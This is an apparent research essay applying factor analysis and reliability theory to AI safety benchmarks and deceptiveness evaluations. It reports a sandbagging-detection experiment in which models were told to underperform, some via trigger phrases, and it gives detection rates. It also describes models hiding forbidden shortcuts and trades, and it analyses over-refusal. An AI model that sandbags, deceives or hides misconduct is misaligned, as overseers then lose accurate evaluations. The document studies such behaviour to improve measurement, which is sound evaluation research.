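Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which these methods were designed. Human tests usually have far more test-takers than questions, but here there were far more questions than models. When the August researchers fitted the AdvBench data separately for each half of their models, the 25 most discriminating questions in one half kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination in the other. Priors that discouraged extreme values raised this to 68 per cent, and the main results use these priors.

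The table shows what each benchmark tests according to the study, and the factor it ended up on.

| Benchmark | Tests | Scored by | Questions | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harm refusal | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
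| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity program | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Harm refusal | Phrase matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Phrase matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

Only three of the five harm-refusal benchmarks loaded on the refusal strictness factor. The researchers describe their factor names as summaries of the loadings, "not necessarily validated constructs". In an online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they say they "eyeballed carefully" when choosing the names and that the names could use more validation.

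### Two factors or three

One factor is clearly too few. It explains 47 per cent of the variance in the abilities and fits badly: its RMSEA is 0.32, and a close fit requires a value below 0.06. Two factors explain 69 per cent, with a CFI of 0.88. Three factors explain 77 per cent and raise the CFI to 0.97, above the usual threshold of 0.95.

Other criteria give conflicting results about the third factor. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random data of the same size would. One version keeps three factors, but the version based on principal components keeps two. BIC also supports two when the researchers analyse individual questions instead of benchmark abilities. RMSEA improves with each added factor but never reaches close fit. The researchers use three factors but regard only the finding of at least two as robust.

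### Where the indicators fall

The study doesn't check whether its factors are identified. The calculations below, which are not in the study, apply the identification rules to its published correlations.

Eight benchmarks give 36 equations. A three-factor model has 24 loadings and eight unique variances, but rotation makes three values arbitrary, leaving 29 unknowns. The seven spare equations, called degrees of freedom, make it possible to test the model. Eight benchmarks also exceed the seven that Anderson and Rubin's condition requires for three factors.

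But that condition also depends on which benchmarks reflect which factors. If TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer are the only benchmarks that reflect truthfulness, removing either leaves only one, and the remaining seven benchmarks can't form two groups that each reflect all three factors. Contextual harm has the same problem. Both factors therefore depend on the two-indicator rule, which requires pure indicators and a correlation with another factor.

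Refusal strictness has four indicators, so it doesn't need that rule. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, and one correlates with OR-Bench-Hard at −0.77 and the other at −0.67. The three-indicator formula gives OR-Bench-Hard a squared loading of 0.77 × 0.67 / 0.89 = 0.58. It gives 1.02 for whichever of the other two correlates more strongly with OR-Bench-Hard, and 0.77 for the remaining one.

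A squared loading of 1.02 is impossible, but it would be 1.00 if the two harm benchmarks correlated at 0.87 instead of 0.89, so chance could easily explain the excess. The harm benchmarks may also both measure something that OR-Bench-Hard doesn't, such as a tendency to refuse only really harmful requests. Evaluators could test for this using the tetrad products, with AHB as a fourth indicator.

### The truthfulness pair

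TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52. Even if both are pure, we can infer only the product of their loadings from this correlation, so truthfulness might explain anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent of the variance in TruthfulQA.

Correlations with the refusal benchmarks are too weak to settle this, because the two factors correlate at only 0.01. If the two loadings were equal, at 0.72, each benchmark would correlate at about 0.007 with a refusal benchmark that loads at 0.95. With 134 models, the typical chance error is 0.09, more than ten times as large. Only a correlation between truthfulness and contextual harm, which the study doesn't report, could determine the two loadings separately.

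Do-Not-Answer is also an unlikely measure of truthfulness. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains 939 questions that a responsible model should not simply answer, 155 of them about misinformation. A model can pass by refusing, by disputing the assumption behind the question, or by giving general advice with suitable disclaimers. Disputing false assumptions may be what the benchmark has in common with TruthfulQA, but because refusing also counts as a pass, it probably reflects refusal strictness too.

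Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA largely tracks general capability, so the shared factor could also be knowledge. The August battery has no capability test to separate knowledge from truthfulness.

### The contextual harm pair

The correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC would, on its own, leave their loadings just as uncertain. But contextual harm also correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. If both benchmarks had loadings of 0.76, each would correlate at about 0.47 with a refusal benchmark that loads at 0.95, far more than chance error would produce. Comparing their correlations with HarmBench would therefore give the ratio of their loadings, as long as both are pure and their errors are unrelated.

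Errors on these two benchmarks may be related, because they are the only two scored by phrase matching, which looks for stock expressions of refusal. If some AI models refuse in unusual words, the program will misjudge them on both. The factor could then partly reflect how models word their refusals.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, provide some evidence against this. They compared phrase matching with GPT-4's judgements on samples of answers and found differences of only 2.4 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2 per cent for Llama 3 70B. Newer models may be harder to score by phrase matching because they increasingly avoid outright refusals (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Health-ORSC-Bench*).

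The name "contextual harm" is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues built Health-ORSC to measure over-refusal and safe completion (giving useful but cautious help). They rewrote harmful health prompts into harmless ones that still look risky. In the August study, a score of 1 means the model gave the response the benchmark rewards, which for a harmless prompt would normally be an answer. Health-ORSC should therefore correlate negatively with benchmarks that reward refusal, as OR-Bench-Hard does, but its correlation with AdvBench is +0.58.

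If refusals counted as 1 instead, the positive correlation would make sense. But Health-ORSC should then have a strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard, and the researchers report that the contextual harm pair does not show the trade-off with over-refusal that the refusal benchmarks do. Perhaps some models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would raise their scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Contextual harm would then reflect this skill, which might be a capability.

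### A correlation that purity rules out

AHB, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests written in unusual styles, correlates at −0.56 with TruthfulQA. If AHB reflected only refusal strictness and TruthfulQA only truthfulness, their correlation would be the product of their loadings and the 0.01 correlation between those two traits, so it would be at most 0.01 in size. The observed correlation is more than six times as large as the typical chance error.

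At least one of the two benchmarks, TruthfulQA or AHB, must therefore have a cross-loading, unless their unique parts are correlated. If it is TruthfulQA, its loading on refusal strictness must be at least 0.56 in absolute value, even if AHB measures strictness perfectly, so strictness would account for at least 31 per cent of the variance in TruthfulQA. One possible reason is that strict models hedge or decline more often, and the similarity program gives such answers lower scores. In that case, TruthfulQA should also correlate negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. If those correlations are near zero, the cross-loading is probably in AHB.

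The factor analysis lets every benchmark load on all three factors, so it allows for a cross-loading. But a cross-loading is inconsistent with the simpler picture of three separate groups of benchmarks. It also means that the two-indicator rule can't be relied on for truthfulness, regardless of how truthfulness correlates with contextual harm.

The researchers acknowledge that their first step assumes each question reflects a single ability. To check this, they fitted a model that lets each of 5,055 questions load on up to four dimensions, and tested how well it predicted the answers of AI models left out of the fitting. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood, a measure of predictive accuracy, by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Even with one dimension, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench loaded on it at 0.92 and 0.90, and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64.

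This is good evidence that the battery measures more than one thing and that refusal strictness isn't an artefact of the two-step method. It is much weaker evidence about purity, because a model that allows cross-loadings can give the same number of dimensions whether the cross-loadings are large or small. The loadings of TruthfulQA and AHB in the three-dimensional version would be a direct test of purity.

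A single benchmark may also measure several dispositions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 81 AI models to 398 HarmBench questions. It compared a single factor with separate factors for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Separate factors predicted held-out answers better, with a log-loss of 0.258 against 0.322 for the best one-factor version (lower is better).

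Copyright was the most distinct group, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. But separating direct from contextual requests still helped after the researchers removed the copyright questions. The direct and contextual factors correlated at 0.785, so a single HarmBench score summarises those two groups reasonably well, though it mixes two factors.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) points to capability as another influence. It analysed 100 AI models on 16 benchmarks and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. HarmBench scores had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with the safety dimension, but also correlated at 0.32 with reasoning.

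### The reversed benchmark

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so strict models do badly on it. This makes it a reversed indicator, which is a problem only when evaluators average its scores with those from other benchmarks. It doesn't hinder identification, because a negative loading is as informative as a positive one.

Suppose one model refuses every request and another refuses none. The strict model scores 100 on HarmBench, 100 on SORRY-Bench and 0 on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67. The lenient model scores 0, 0 and 100, for an average of 33. If evaluators reverse the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, the averages become 100 and 0, and the difference between the models triples.

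The study's results show the same effect. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises the mean correlation among the three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. It also makes their average easier to estimate from a few questions. With 25 questions chosen to suit each model, the rank correlation between the estimated and full averages rose from 0.79 to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, it rose from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random questions. The raw scores on all eight have a mean correlation of only 0.10, partly because other benchmarks also conflict, such as AHB and TruthfulQA.

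However, the reversed average measures strictness, not safety. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one would score 100 on the raw average of the three benchmarks but 67 on the reversed one, below the model that refuses everything. Evaluators should therefore reverse the score to measure a disposition, but report the two kinds of refusal separately to find out whether a model behaves well. Averaging all eight raw scores also rewards indiscriminate refusal, because five of the benchmarks test harm refusal and only one is labelled as testing over-refusal.

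Models that refuse more harmful prompts don't always refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two across 32 models, which fits a single strictness factor. But they chose the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard because several leading models had already refused them, which may exaggerate the trade-off. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only −0.099 between the rates of carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones across 72 models. Most of these models rarely refused the harmless instructions, so there was less variation to correlate.

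Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found that Llama models tended to be strict, while DeepSeek and Qwen models tended to be permissive. But they warn that a model can refuse harmless prompts too often and still comply with harmful ones. If that is common, refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones should be two related factors, and each would need its own indicators.

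### Short tests and changed behaviour

The researchers also used their question-level results to shorten the benchmarks. They built a 25-question test for each factor and tried it on AI models they had not used to choose the questions. The short tests' rankings correlated with those from the full benchmarks at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.89 for contextual harm and 0.83 for truthfulness. A short test saves money but doesn't identify a factor any better, because it reproduces the full score, including any part that reflects something other than the factor.

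Another use is to detect sandbagging, which here means a model behaves differently because it is being tested. The researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible on HarmBench, either throughout or only on certain questions. They then looked for answer patterns that were unlikely at the model's estimated ability, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones.

With a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, this caught 90 per cent of runs in which models were cautious only in their weakest category of harm, and 97 per cent of those in which a trigger phrase made them cautious. It caught only 35 per cent of runs in which models were uniformly cautious, because those models looked like ordinary strict ones. Comparing a model's ability with its own earlier estimate caught 84 per cent of those runs. The researchers point out that models trained to sandbag may be harder to catch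 than models told to do so.

### Benchmarks that would repair the weak factors

Truthfulness needs at least one more pure indicator, and two more would allow a test of the factor. The MASK benchmark's accuracy score is one candidate. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52. If the MASK score correlated at 0.5 with TruthfulQA and 0.4 with Do-Not-Answer, and all three were pure, the squared loadings would be 0.52 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.65 for TruthfulQA and 0.52 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.42 for Do-Not-Answer.

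Do-Not-Answer is probably impure, so a better addition would be a set of harmless questions that contain false assumptions, with no credit for refusing. MASK's honesty score and a few capability tests would then help show whether the factor is honesty, knowledge or both.

The easiest check on the contextual harm factor is to have a language model rescore the existing answers to AdvBench and Health-ORSC. If AdvBench then grouped with the other harm-refusal benchmarks, phrase matching probably produced the factor. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC still formed a separate factor, it would need a third benchmark with a different scoring method.

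Zhang and colleagues describe two benchmarks that could be added. MedSafetyBench has 1,800 harmful medical requests, but it was a source of the prompts they rewrote for Health-ORSC, so the two benchmarks' errors may be related. CARES has 18,000 health prompts and was not one of their sources. It tests unsafe compliance and over-refusal, which evaluators should score separately. HarmBench's contextual questions could serve as another indicator if evaluators separated them from the direct requests and used a different judge for each group.

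## How many indicators it takes to score one model

Three good indicators can identify a factor, but they give only a rough score for a single AI model. The number needed for a precise score depends on how strongly the indicators correlate with each other. For a reliability of 0.9, evaluators need 8 indicators if the mean correlation is 0.54, and 76 if it is 0.107. Even a precise score poorly predicts what the model will do in any one situation.

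### The error in a single score

Suppose three evaluations of deceptiveness each have a loading of 0.7, and the evaluators know this exactly. To score an AI model, they estimate its value of F from its three standardised results. With k equally good indicators, the best estimate shares this proportion of its variance with the factor:

ρ² = kλ² / (1 + (k − 1)λ²) = 3 × 0.49 / (1 + 2 × 0.49) = 0.74

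The other 26 per cent of the factor's variance remains unexplained, so the error in a model's score has a standard deviation of √0.26, or 0.51, about half that of the factor.

To get the best estimate, the evaluators multiply the sum of the three results by 0.354. A model that is one standard deviation above average on all three gets an estimate of 1.06. If the factor and the errors follow normal distributions, there is a 95 per cent chance that the model's deceptiveness is between 0.07 and 2.06. The model could be anywhere from about average to among the most deceptive 2 per cent of models.

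The evaluators' estimates will also put about one in six randomly chosen pairs of models in the wrong order. With a reliability of 0.9, this would still happen for about one pair in ten.

A fourth indicator makes the one-factor model testable but may hardly improve the scores. The trading, coding and sales evaluations used earlier have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the best estimate from them shares 77 per cent of its variance with the factor. Adding the hiring evaluation, which has a loading of 0.5, raises this to 78 per cent.

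When loadings differ, the best estimate weights each result by λ/(1 − λ²), so trading counts 2.4 times as much as sales. A simple average of the three results does nearly as well, at 74 per cent, and doesn't require the evaluators to know the loadings.

### Factor score indeterminacy

The one-factor model does not determine each AI model's value of F, even if the one-factor model fits perfectly and the evaluators know every loading. Statisticians call this factor score indeterminacy. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, points out that infinitely many sets of factor scores fit any such model equally well, and that few textbooks mention this.

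Two of these sets are easy to construct. The first adds 0.51 × s to the best estimate for every AI model, where s is any variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 that is unrelated to the three evaluation results. The new scores have a variance of 1, correlate at 0.7 with each evaluation, and leave each evaluation with a unique part that is unrelated to the scores and to the other unique parts. They therefore meet every requirement that the model places on F. The second set subtracts 0.51 × s instead and meets the same requirements.

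The table shows two AI models. Model A is one standard deviation above average on all three evaluations and has an s of 1. Model B is one standard deviation above average on two evaluations and average on the third, and has an s of −1.

| | Best estimate | First set of scores | Second set of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.06 | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.21 |

Model A is more deceptive than Model B in the first set and less deceptive in the second. No result from the three evaluations could show which set is right.

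In 1955 the psychometrician Louis Guttman proposed measuring the problem by the lowest correlation that two equally valid sets of scores can have. The sets share the best estimate, which has a variance of ρ², and differ in the sign of the rest, which has a variance of 1 − ρ². Their correlation is therefore

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

With three loadings of 0.7, it is 0.48. For it to reach 0.8, ρ² would have to be 0.9.

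Two indicators can leave the scores almost completely undetermined. Ward shows in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* that if two equally good indicators correlate at 1/3, two valid sets of scores can have a correlation of zero. Ward advises using at least six to eight items per scale, but this may not be enough when the items correlate weakly. In Ward's example, where single measurements have a reliability of 0.25, eight of them give a ρ² of 0.73, and the correlation between two valid sets of scores can still be as low as 0.45.

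Psychometricians disagree about what indeterminacy means. Ward cites Roderick McDonald's view that factor scores are unique but unknown. On that view, each AI model has one true degree of deceptiveness, and the 0.48 only measures the evaluators' ignorance. Others think the evaluations do not single out one variable that "deceptiveness" could refer to. The disagreement makes little difference to scoring a particular model, because the estimate has the same error on both views and more indicators reduce that error.

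Evaluators could easily report the degree of indeterminacy, because the free statistics package psych includes a function for calculating it. Researchers in other fields rarely report it, as the Personality Project notes in its documentation for the package.

The figures above assume that each evaluation produces a continuous score. A yes-or-no result contains less information. Worku simulated batteries with three to eight indicators per factor and found that estimates based on only a few yes-or-no indicators recovered the true factor scores poorly.

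### The Spearman–Brown formula

Evaluators can use the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate how many indicators they need from the mean correlation between them. Charles Spearman and William Brown published the formula separately in 1910.

Suppose k standardised indicators all correlate at r and have unrelated errors. Each gets a share r of its variance from the factor, so averaging them leaves a variance of r from the factor. The remaining variance of each indicator, 1 − r, partly cancels out in the average and shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The reliability R of the average is the factor's share of the total:

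R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the earlier formula for ρ² with r in place of λ², so with equal loadings the reliability of the average is also the proportion of variance it shares with the factor. To find the number of indicators, multiply both sides by the denominator and collect the terms in k:

R(1 − r) = kr(1 − R)

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For a reliability of 0.9 and a mean correlation of 0.54, k is 0.9 × 0.46 / (0.54 × 0.1) = 7.7, so the evaluators need 8 indicators. The table gives the number for other cases. The correlations of 0.54 and 0.107 come from the alignment batteries of Petrova and Burden and of OpenAI. The correlation of 0.49 follows from loadings of 0.7, and 0.23 comes from a study of schoolchildren described below.

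| Mean correlation | For reliability 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 | For 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.49 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.23 | 8 | 14 | 31 | 64 |
| 0.107 | 20 | 34 | 76 | 159 |

Raising reliability from 0.9 to 0.95 takes about twice as many indicators but only reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.32 to 0.22.

The formula assumes that new indicators correlate with the old ones, and with each other, as strongly as the old ones correlate among themselves, so evaluators who write their best scenarios first will need more indicators than the table shows. The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated, so k is the number of different scenarios, not repeated runs of one.

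Even very similar measurements can break these assumptions. *Should researchers use single indicators, best indicators, or multiple indicators* (Hayduk and Littvay, 2012) describes an experiment on personal space in which an experimenter walked towards participants, who called a stop when they began to feel uncomfortable. The researchers measured the stopping distance ten times with the same people and method, but a one-factor model clearly failed to fit. A model that allowed each person's preference to change between measurements did fit. An AI agent's behaviour might change in the same way over a long session, because earlier episodes remain in its context.

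Reliability also depends on which AI models take the tests. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group. The same test would have a reliability of 0.87 in a group whose scores have twice the standard deviation, although it would be no more precise for any individual.

Conversely, evaluators need more indicators when they study a narrow range of models. Suppose they give the evaluations with loadings of 0.7 to models whose deceptiveness has half the standard deviation. The correlation between evaluations falls from 0.49 to 0.19, and the number needed for a reliability of 0.9 rises from 10 to 38. Evaluators comparing successive versions of one developer's system therefore need many more indicators than those comparing systems from across the industry.

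### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

A shared method can raise reliability without raising validity, which is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. In the earlier battery with a single judge, for example, each evaluation had a loading of only 0.4 on deceptiveness, but the judge's preferences raised the correlations between evaluations from 0.16 to 0.54.

According to the formula, the average of eight of these evaluations has a reliability of 0.90. But it shares only 27 per cent of its variance with deceptiveness.

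If eight judges with unrelated preferences each graded one evaluation, the correlations would drop to 0.16 and the reliability to 0.60, and the average would share 60 per cent of its variance with deceptiveness. Someone who compared the two batteries by reliability would choose the one whose average shares less than half as much of its variance with deceptiveness.

### Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty

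Psychologists tried to measure a disposition to deceive long before anyone tested AI models for it. In the classic study, Hugh Hartshorne, Mark May and their colleagues gave about 11,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal while apparently unobserved (*Studies in the nature of character*, Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1928).

The tests worked in different ways:

- In a copying test, children sat an exam and handed in their papers. The researchers secretly recorded the answers, then returned the papers with an answer key for the children to mark themselves. Any altered answers showed cheating.
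- In a peeping test, children had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut. A score too high to be plausible meant that they had looked.
- In athletic contests, children measured and reported their own results, which the researchers compared with results they had observed.
- In a stealing test, children worked on a puzzle that used coins and then returned the box. The researchers had marked the boxes and could see whose coins were missing.
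- To detect lying, the researchers asked children whether they had cheated, and whether they always did various good things that hardly any child always does.

This design avoids several problems in AI safety batteries. The researchers scored behaviour instead of impressions, so no single judge's taste could affect all the results. The settings included classrooms, homes, parties and sports, and the children mostly didn't know what the tests were for.

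Two single tests of different kinds typically correlated at about 0.23. Tests that used the same technique in the same setting agreed more closely. A child who copied answers in one exam would often copy in another, but might well be honest at a party. Hartshorne and colleagues concluded that honesty isn't a single trait, and that children learn to be honest or dishonest in particular kinds of situation. Psychologists came to call this the doctrine of specificity.

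Combining the tests gives a much more reliable measure. Nine tests that correlate at 0.23 have a combined reliability of 0.73, and ten have a reliability of 0.75. Hartshorne and May themselves compared a single test of deception to a single question on an intelligence test, and wrote that ten tests could predict a child's average behaviour in ten similar situations.

Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963, using the more reliable tests. He found a general component that accounted for 35 to 43 per cent of the variance, and concluded that children bring some general tendency towards honesty to each situation. He still agreed with Hartshorne and May that children can't be divided into the honest and the dishonest.

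Burton's percentages are consistent with the low correlations. If six tests all correlated with one another at 0.23, their first component would capture (1 + 5 × 0.23)/6, or 36 per cent, of the variance. Whether that seems high or low depends on how consistently honest or dishonest a researcher expects each child to be across situations. Felipe Romero (2025) makes a similar point about the modern debate over character. Sceptics argue that traits influence behaviour less than people intuitively expect, but they seldom quantify that expectation.

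### The aggregation argument

In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued that psychologists had underestimated the consistency of behaviour because they studied single acts. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Correlations between single days were often below 0.3, but those between averages over about two weeks were often above 0.8. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts a similar increase. If single days correlate at 0.3, an average over 14 days has a reliability of 0.86.

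J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues applied the argument to Hartshorne and May's data in 1983. They pointed out that single tests correlated at only about 0.2, but groups of tests often correlated at 0.5 to 0.6 with other groups or with teachers' ratings. The formula again gives a similar figure. If all the tests correlate with each other at 0.2, two batteries of five will correlate at 0.56.

Averages over days are weaker evidence for a general disposition than averages over different situations. In *Character and Consistency*, the philosopher John Doris calls a trait stable if it shows repeatedly under similar conditions, and consistent if it shows across conditions that vary widely. A child who copies in every spelling test has a stable habit, but may be honest everywhere else.

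Walter Mischel and Philip Peake made this objection to Epstein in 1982. They measured college students' conscientiousness through many behaviours, such as attending class and keeping tidy notes. Each behaviour looked stable when averaged over repeated occasions, but the correlations between different behaviours still averaged only about 0.13. With correlations that low, a score would need 61 different behaviours to reach a reliability of 0.9.

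An average of many behaviours can be reliable even when the correlations between different situations are low. With 61 behaviours, the average would precisely measure a tendency, but that tendency would account for only 13 per cent of the variance in each behaviour. Whether the tendency is worth measuring depends on what evaluators want to predict.

### Averages and single acts

An average over many tests predicts other such averages well but predicts a single test poorly. If tests correlate with each other at 0.23, each correlates with the trait they share at √0.23, or 0.48. Even an infinitely long battery would therefore correlate with one further test at no more than 0.48, leaving 77 per cent of that test's variance unpredicted. If scores are normally distributed, a child who is two standard deviations more honest than average would still cheat more than the average child on about one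 test in seven.

Doris has argued that someone who behaves very well on average may still have done something heinous, so a good average isn't enough to call them virtuous. *Challenging Doris' Attack on Aggregation* replies that averages predict extreme single acts very well, and so justify confidence that people with high averages won't do heinous things.

The factor model partly supports both sides. Suppose evaluations of AI models also correlate at 0.23, and that a result counts as extreme if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations above average. Under normal distributions, a model one standard deviation above average in deceptiveness would produce an extreme result about 1.1 per cent of the time, and a model one standard deviation below average would do so about 0.03 per cent of the time. The first model is about 30 times as likely to do something extreme, so the average is very informative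 about relative risk.

But the second model isn't safe in absolute terms. It would produce about 340 extreme results in a million situations, if each situation had its own independent quirks. The exact figure is unreliable, because real scores may not follow a normal distribution so far from the mean. People use a popular AI model far more than a million times, whereas a person faces relatively few serious temptations in a lifetime. So confidence that would be reasonable for a person with a good record may be misplaced for an AI model.

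The number of indicators needed also depends on the kind of disposition. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris suggests that people may expect loyalty to be unfailing but compassion only some of the time. Bad traits may require very little consistency, so someone who falters only occasionally may count as a coward. If deceptiveness is like cowardice, a developer should care about a model's worst results as well as its average. Finding rare failures takes many trials of the situations where they are most likely, and a battery that measures the average precisely may include few such trials.

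Doris adds that behaviour is good evidence of a trait only in situations where people differ. If nearly everyone at a party is sociable, one guest's sociability reveals little about them. Likewise, an evaluation on which almost every AI model is honest barely helps to rank them, although a lie on it would be especially informative about the model that lied.

### Few indicators or many

Hayduk and Littvay recommend using only the best one or two indicators of each factor, and occasionally three. Their advice is for testing theories about how factors cause one another, not for scoring individuals, so it need not conflict with the numbers above. They argue that a researcher with room for more indicators learns more by measuring another factor than by measuring the same one again.

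Suppose evaluators have three evaluations of deceptiveness, all graded by the same AI judge, and can add only one more. A fourth would slightly improve the scores. But they could instead have the judge grade something unrelated to deceptiveness, such as the style of harmless essays, and use the result as an indicator of the judge's preferences. This could show that much of the apparent deceptiveness reflected the judge's preferences about style. Hayduk and Littvay suggest this approach for shared methods in general.

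They also think that several indicators can give a factor the wrong meaning. A general willingness to deceive might make a model more willing to hide misconduct from a manager, which might make it more willing to hide a forbidden trade. The trading evaluation could be an indicator of any of these three dispositions, and the broader the disposition, the more of the variation in trading scores counts as error. Adding a second evaluation of hiding misconduct from a manager would shift the factor towards willingness to hide misconduct from a manager, even if the evaluators' theory was about a general willingness to deceive.

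Their solution is to fix the best indicator's error variance in advance, as analysts can for a lone indicator, even if the data are enough to estimate it. Because the chosen variance is a judgement, they recommend repeating the analysis with half and then double that value.

For example, suppose trading scores correlate at 0.3 with how often a model breaks other rules, which for simplicity the evaluators measure without error. If 36 per cent of the variance in trading scores is error, the loading is 0.8, and deceptiveness correlates with rule-breaking at 0.3/0.8, or 0.38. An error share of 18 per cent would give a correlation of 0.33, and 72 per cent would give 0.57. Deceptiveness and rule-breaking are related in all three cases, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

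In one of their examples, a survey of Catholic seminary students, two statements about God looked like indicators of the same belief. A model with one factor behind both passed the overall test of fit, but more detailed checks suggested that the two beliefs had different causes and effects. The researchers could not have noticed this if they had averaged the answers first.

Herbert Marsh, Kit-Tai Hau and colleagues recommended the opposite in 1998, based on simulations with between 2 and 12 indicators per factor. More indicators led to fewer impossible solutions and more accurate estimates at every sample size they tried. Many indicators also partly made up for a small sample. According to Worku, they concluded that more indicators and a larger sample are always better where possible.

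In Worku's own simulations of rarely positive yes-or-no indicators, using more indicators per factor also made a solution more likely. With a sample of 100, strong loadings and unrelated factors, 66 per cent of runs had no solution with three indicators per factor, compared with 26 per cent with five and 9 per cent with eight.

The two recommendations concern different problems. Marsh and colleagues simulated data in which every indicator measured its intended factor, so adding indicators could only help. Hayduk and Littvay worry that real indicators often measure something else, and simulations of correct models can't address that.

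If evaluators know that 36 per cent of the variance in trading scores is error, they can correct the correlation between deceptiveness and rule-breaking across many models, because the errors average out. But they can't correct a particular model's score, because they don't know whether its error was positive or negative. With trading as the only indicator, the best estimate of that model's deceptiveness has an error with a standard deviation of 0.6, and only more indicators will reduce it.

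Petrova and Burden had 37 behaviours but only 24 AI models, too few for a standard maximum-likelihood factor analysis of all the behaviours at once. To get both a sound factor model and precise scores, evaluators could use a few carefully chosen indicators to test what the battery measures, then average over many more to score each AI model. The additional indicators would still have to measure the same disposition, which evaluators could check in small groups alongside the chosen ones.

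## Whether a common factor is a disposition

A factor that accounts for the correlations among evaluations may be a disposition, but no number of indicators can prove that it is. Behaviours that reinforce one another can produce the same correlations, and so can developers who train several behaviours at once. Training experiments provide better evidence because researchers change a model and record what else changes. Recent experiments show that many behaviours change together, though probably not because of a single disposition.

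### From correlated scores to a disposition

Suppose evaluators conclude from a battery that a model is deceptive and will deceive its users. They are relying on four premises:

- Scores on the evaluations correlate across AI models.
- A common cause is the best explanation of the correlations.
- The cause lies within each model.
- It will also operate when people use the model.

The correlations are the easiest part to check. Their mean was 0.540 in Petrova and Burden's battery but only 0.107 in OpenAI's. Kearns adds, as Campbell and Fiske did, that indicators of the same thing should correlate more strongly with each other than with indicators of other things. If two mathematics benchmarks correlated no more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz, their scores would be evidence of general benchmark performance, not of mathematical ability.

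### Behaviours that reinforce one another

Scores on intelligence tests all correlate positively, and the traditional explanation is a general factor called g. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) showed that the same pattern can arise without g if mental processes help one another develop. A good memory might help a child learn words, for example, and a large vocabulary might make things easier to remember. Psychologists call this mutualism, a kind of network model in which the variables affect each other directly.

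The evidence for mutualism in human intelligence is mixed. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) examined whether the general factor gets stronger with age, using scores from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. It found only a weak increase up to about age 10, most or all of which seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests.

Something similar could happen when developers train AI models by rewarding success. A model that takes forbidden shortcuts has more to hide, and a model that hides them well will earn more reward for taking them. Suppose four such behaviours have no common cause, but each is raised slightly by the other three:

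x₁ = 0.16(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + e₁

The equations for the other behaviours have the same form, and the e terms are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Adding the four equations shows that the behaviours sum to the sum of the e terms divided by 0.52, and subtracting one equation from another shows that two behaviours differ by the difference between their e terms divided by 1.16. It follows that each behaviour has a variance of 1.48 and each pair has a covariance of 0.74, so every pair correlates at 0.50. All the tetrad products are equal, and a one-factor model fits perfectly with loadings of 0.71, although the equations contain no common factor.

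The same is true of yes-or-no behaviours. In the Ising model, each behaviour x is +1 or −1, and a pattern of behaviours is more likely when more pairs agree. If every pair is connected with the same strength β, and s is the sum of the behaviours, the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(βs²/2). This equals the average of exp(√β · t · s) over a standard normal variable t. For any fixed t, that expression is a product of one term per behaviour, so the behaviours are independent given t. Mathematically, t is a common factor, even though nothing in the network corresponds to it.

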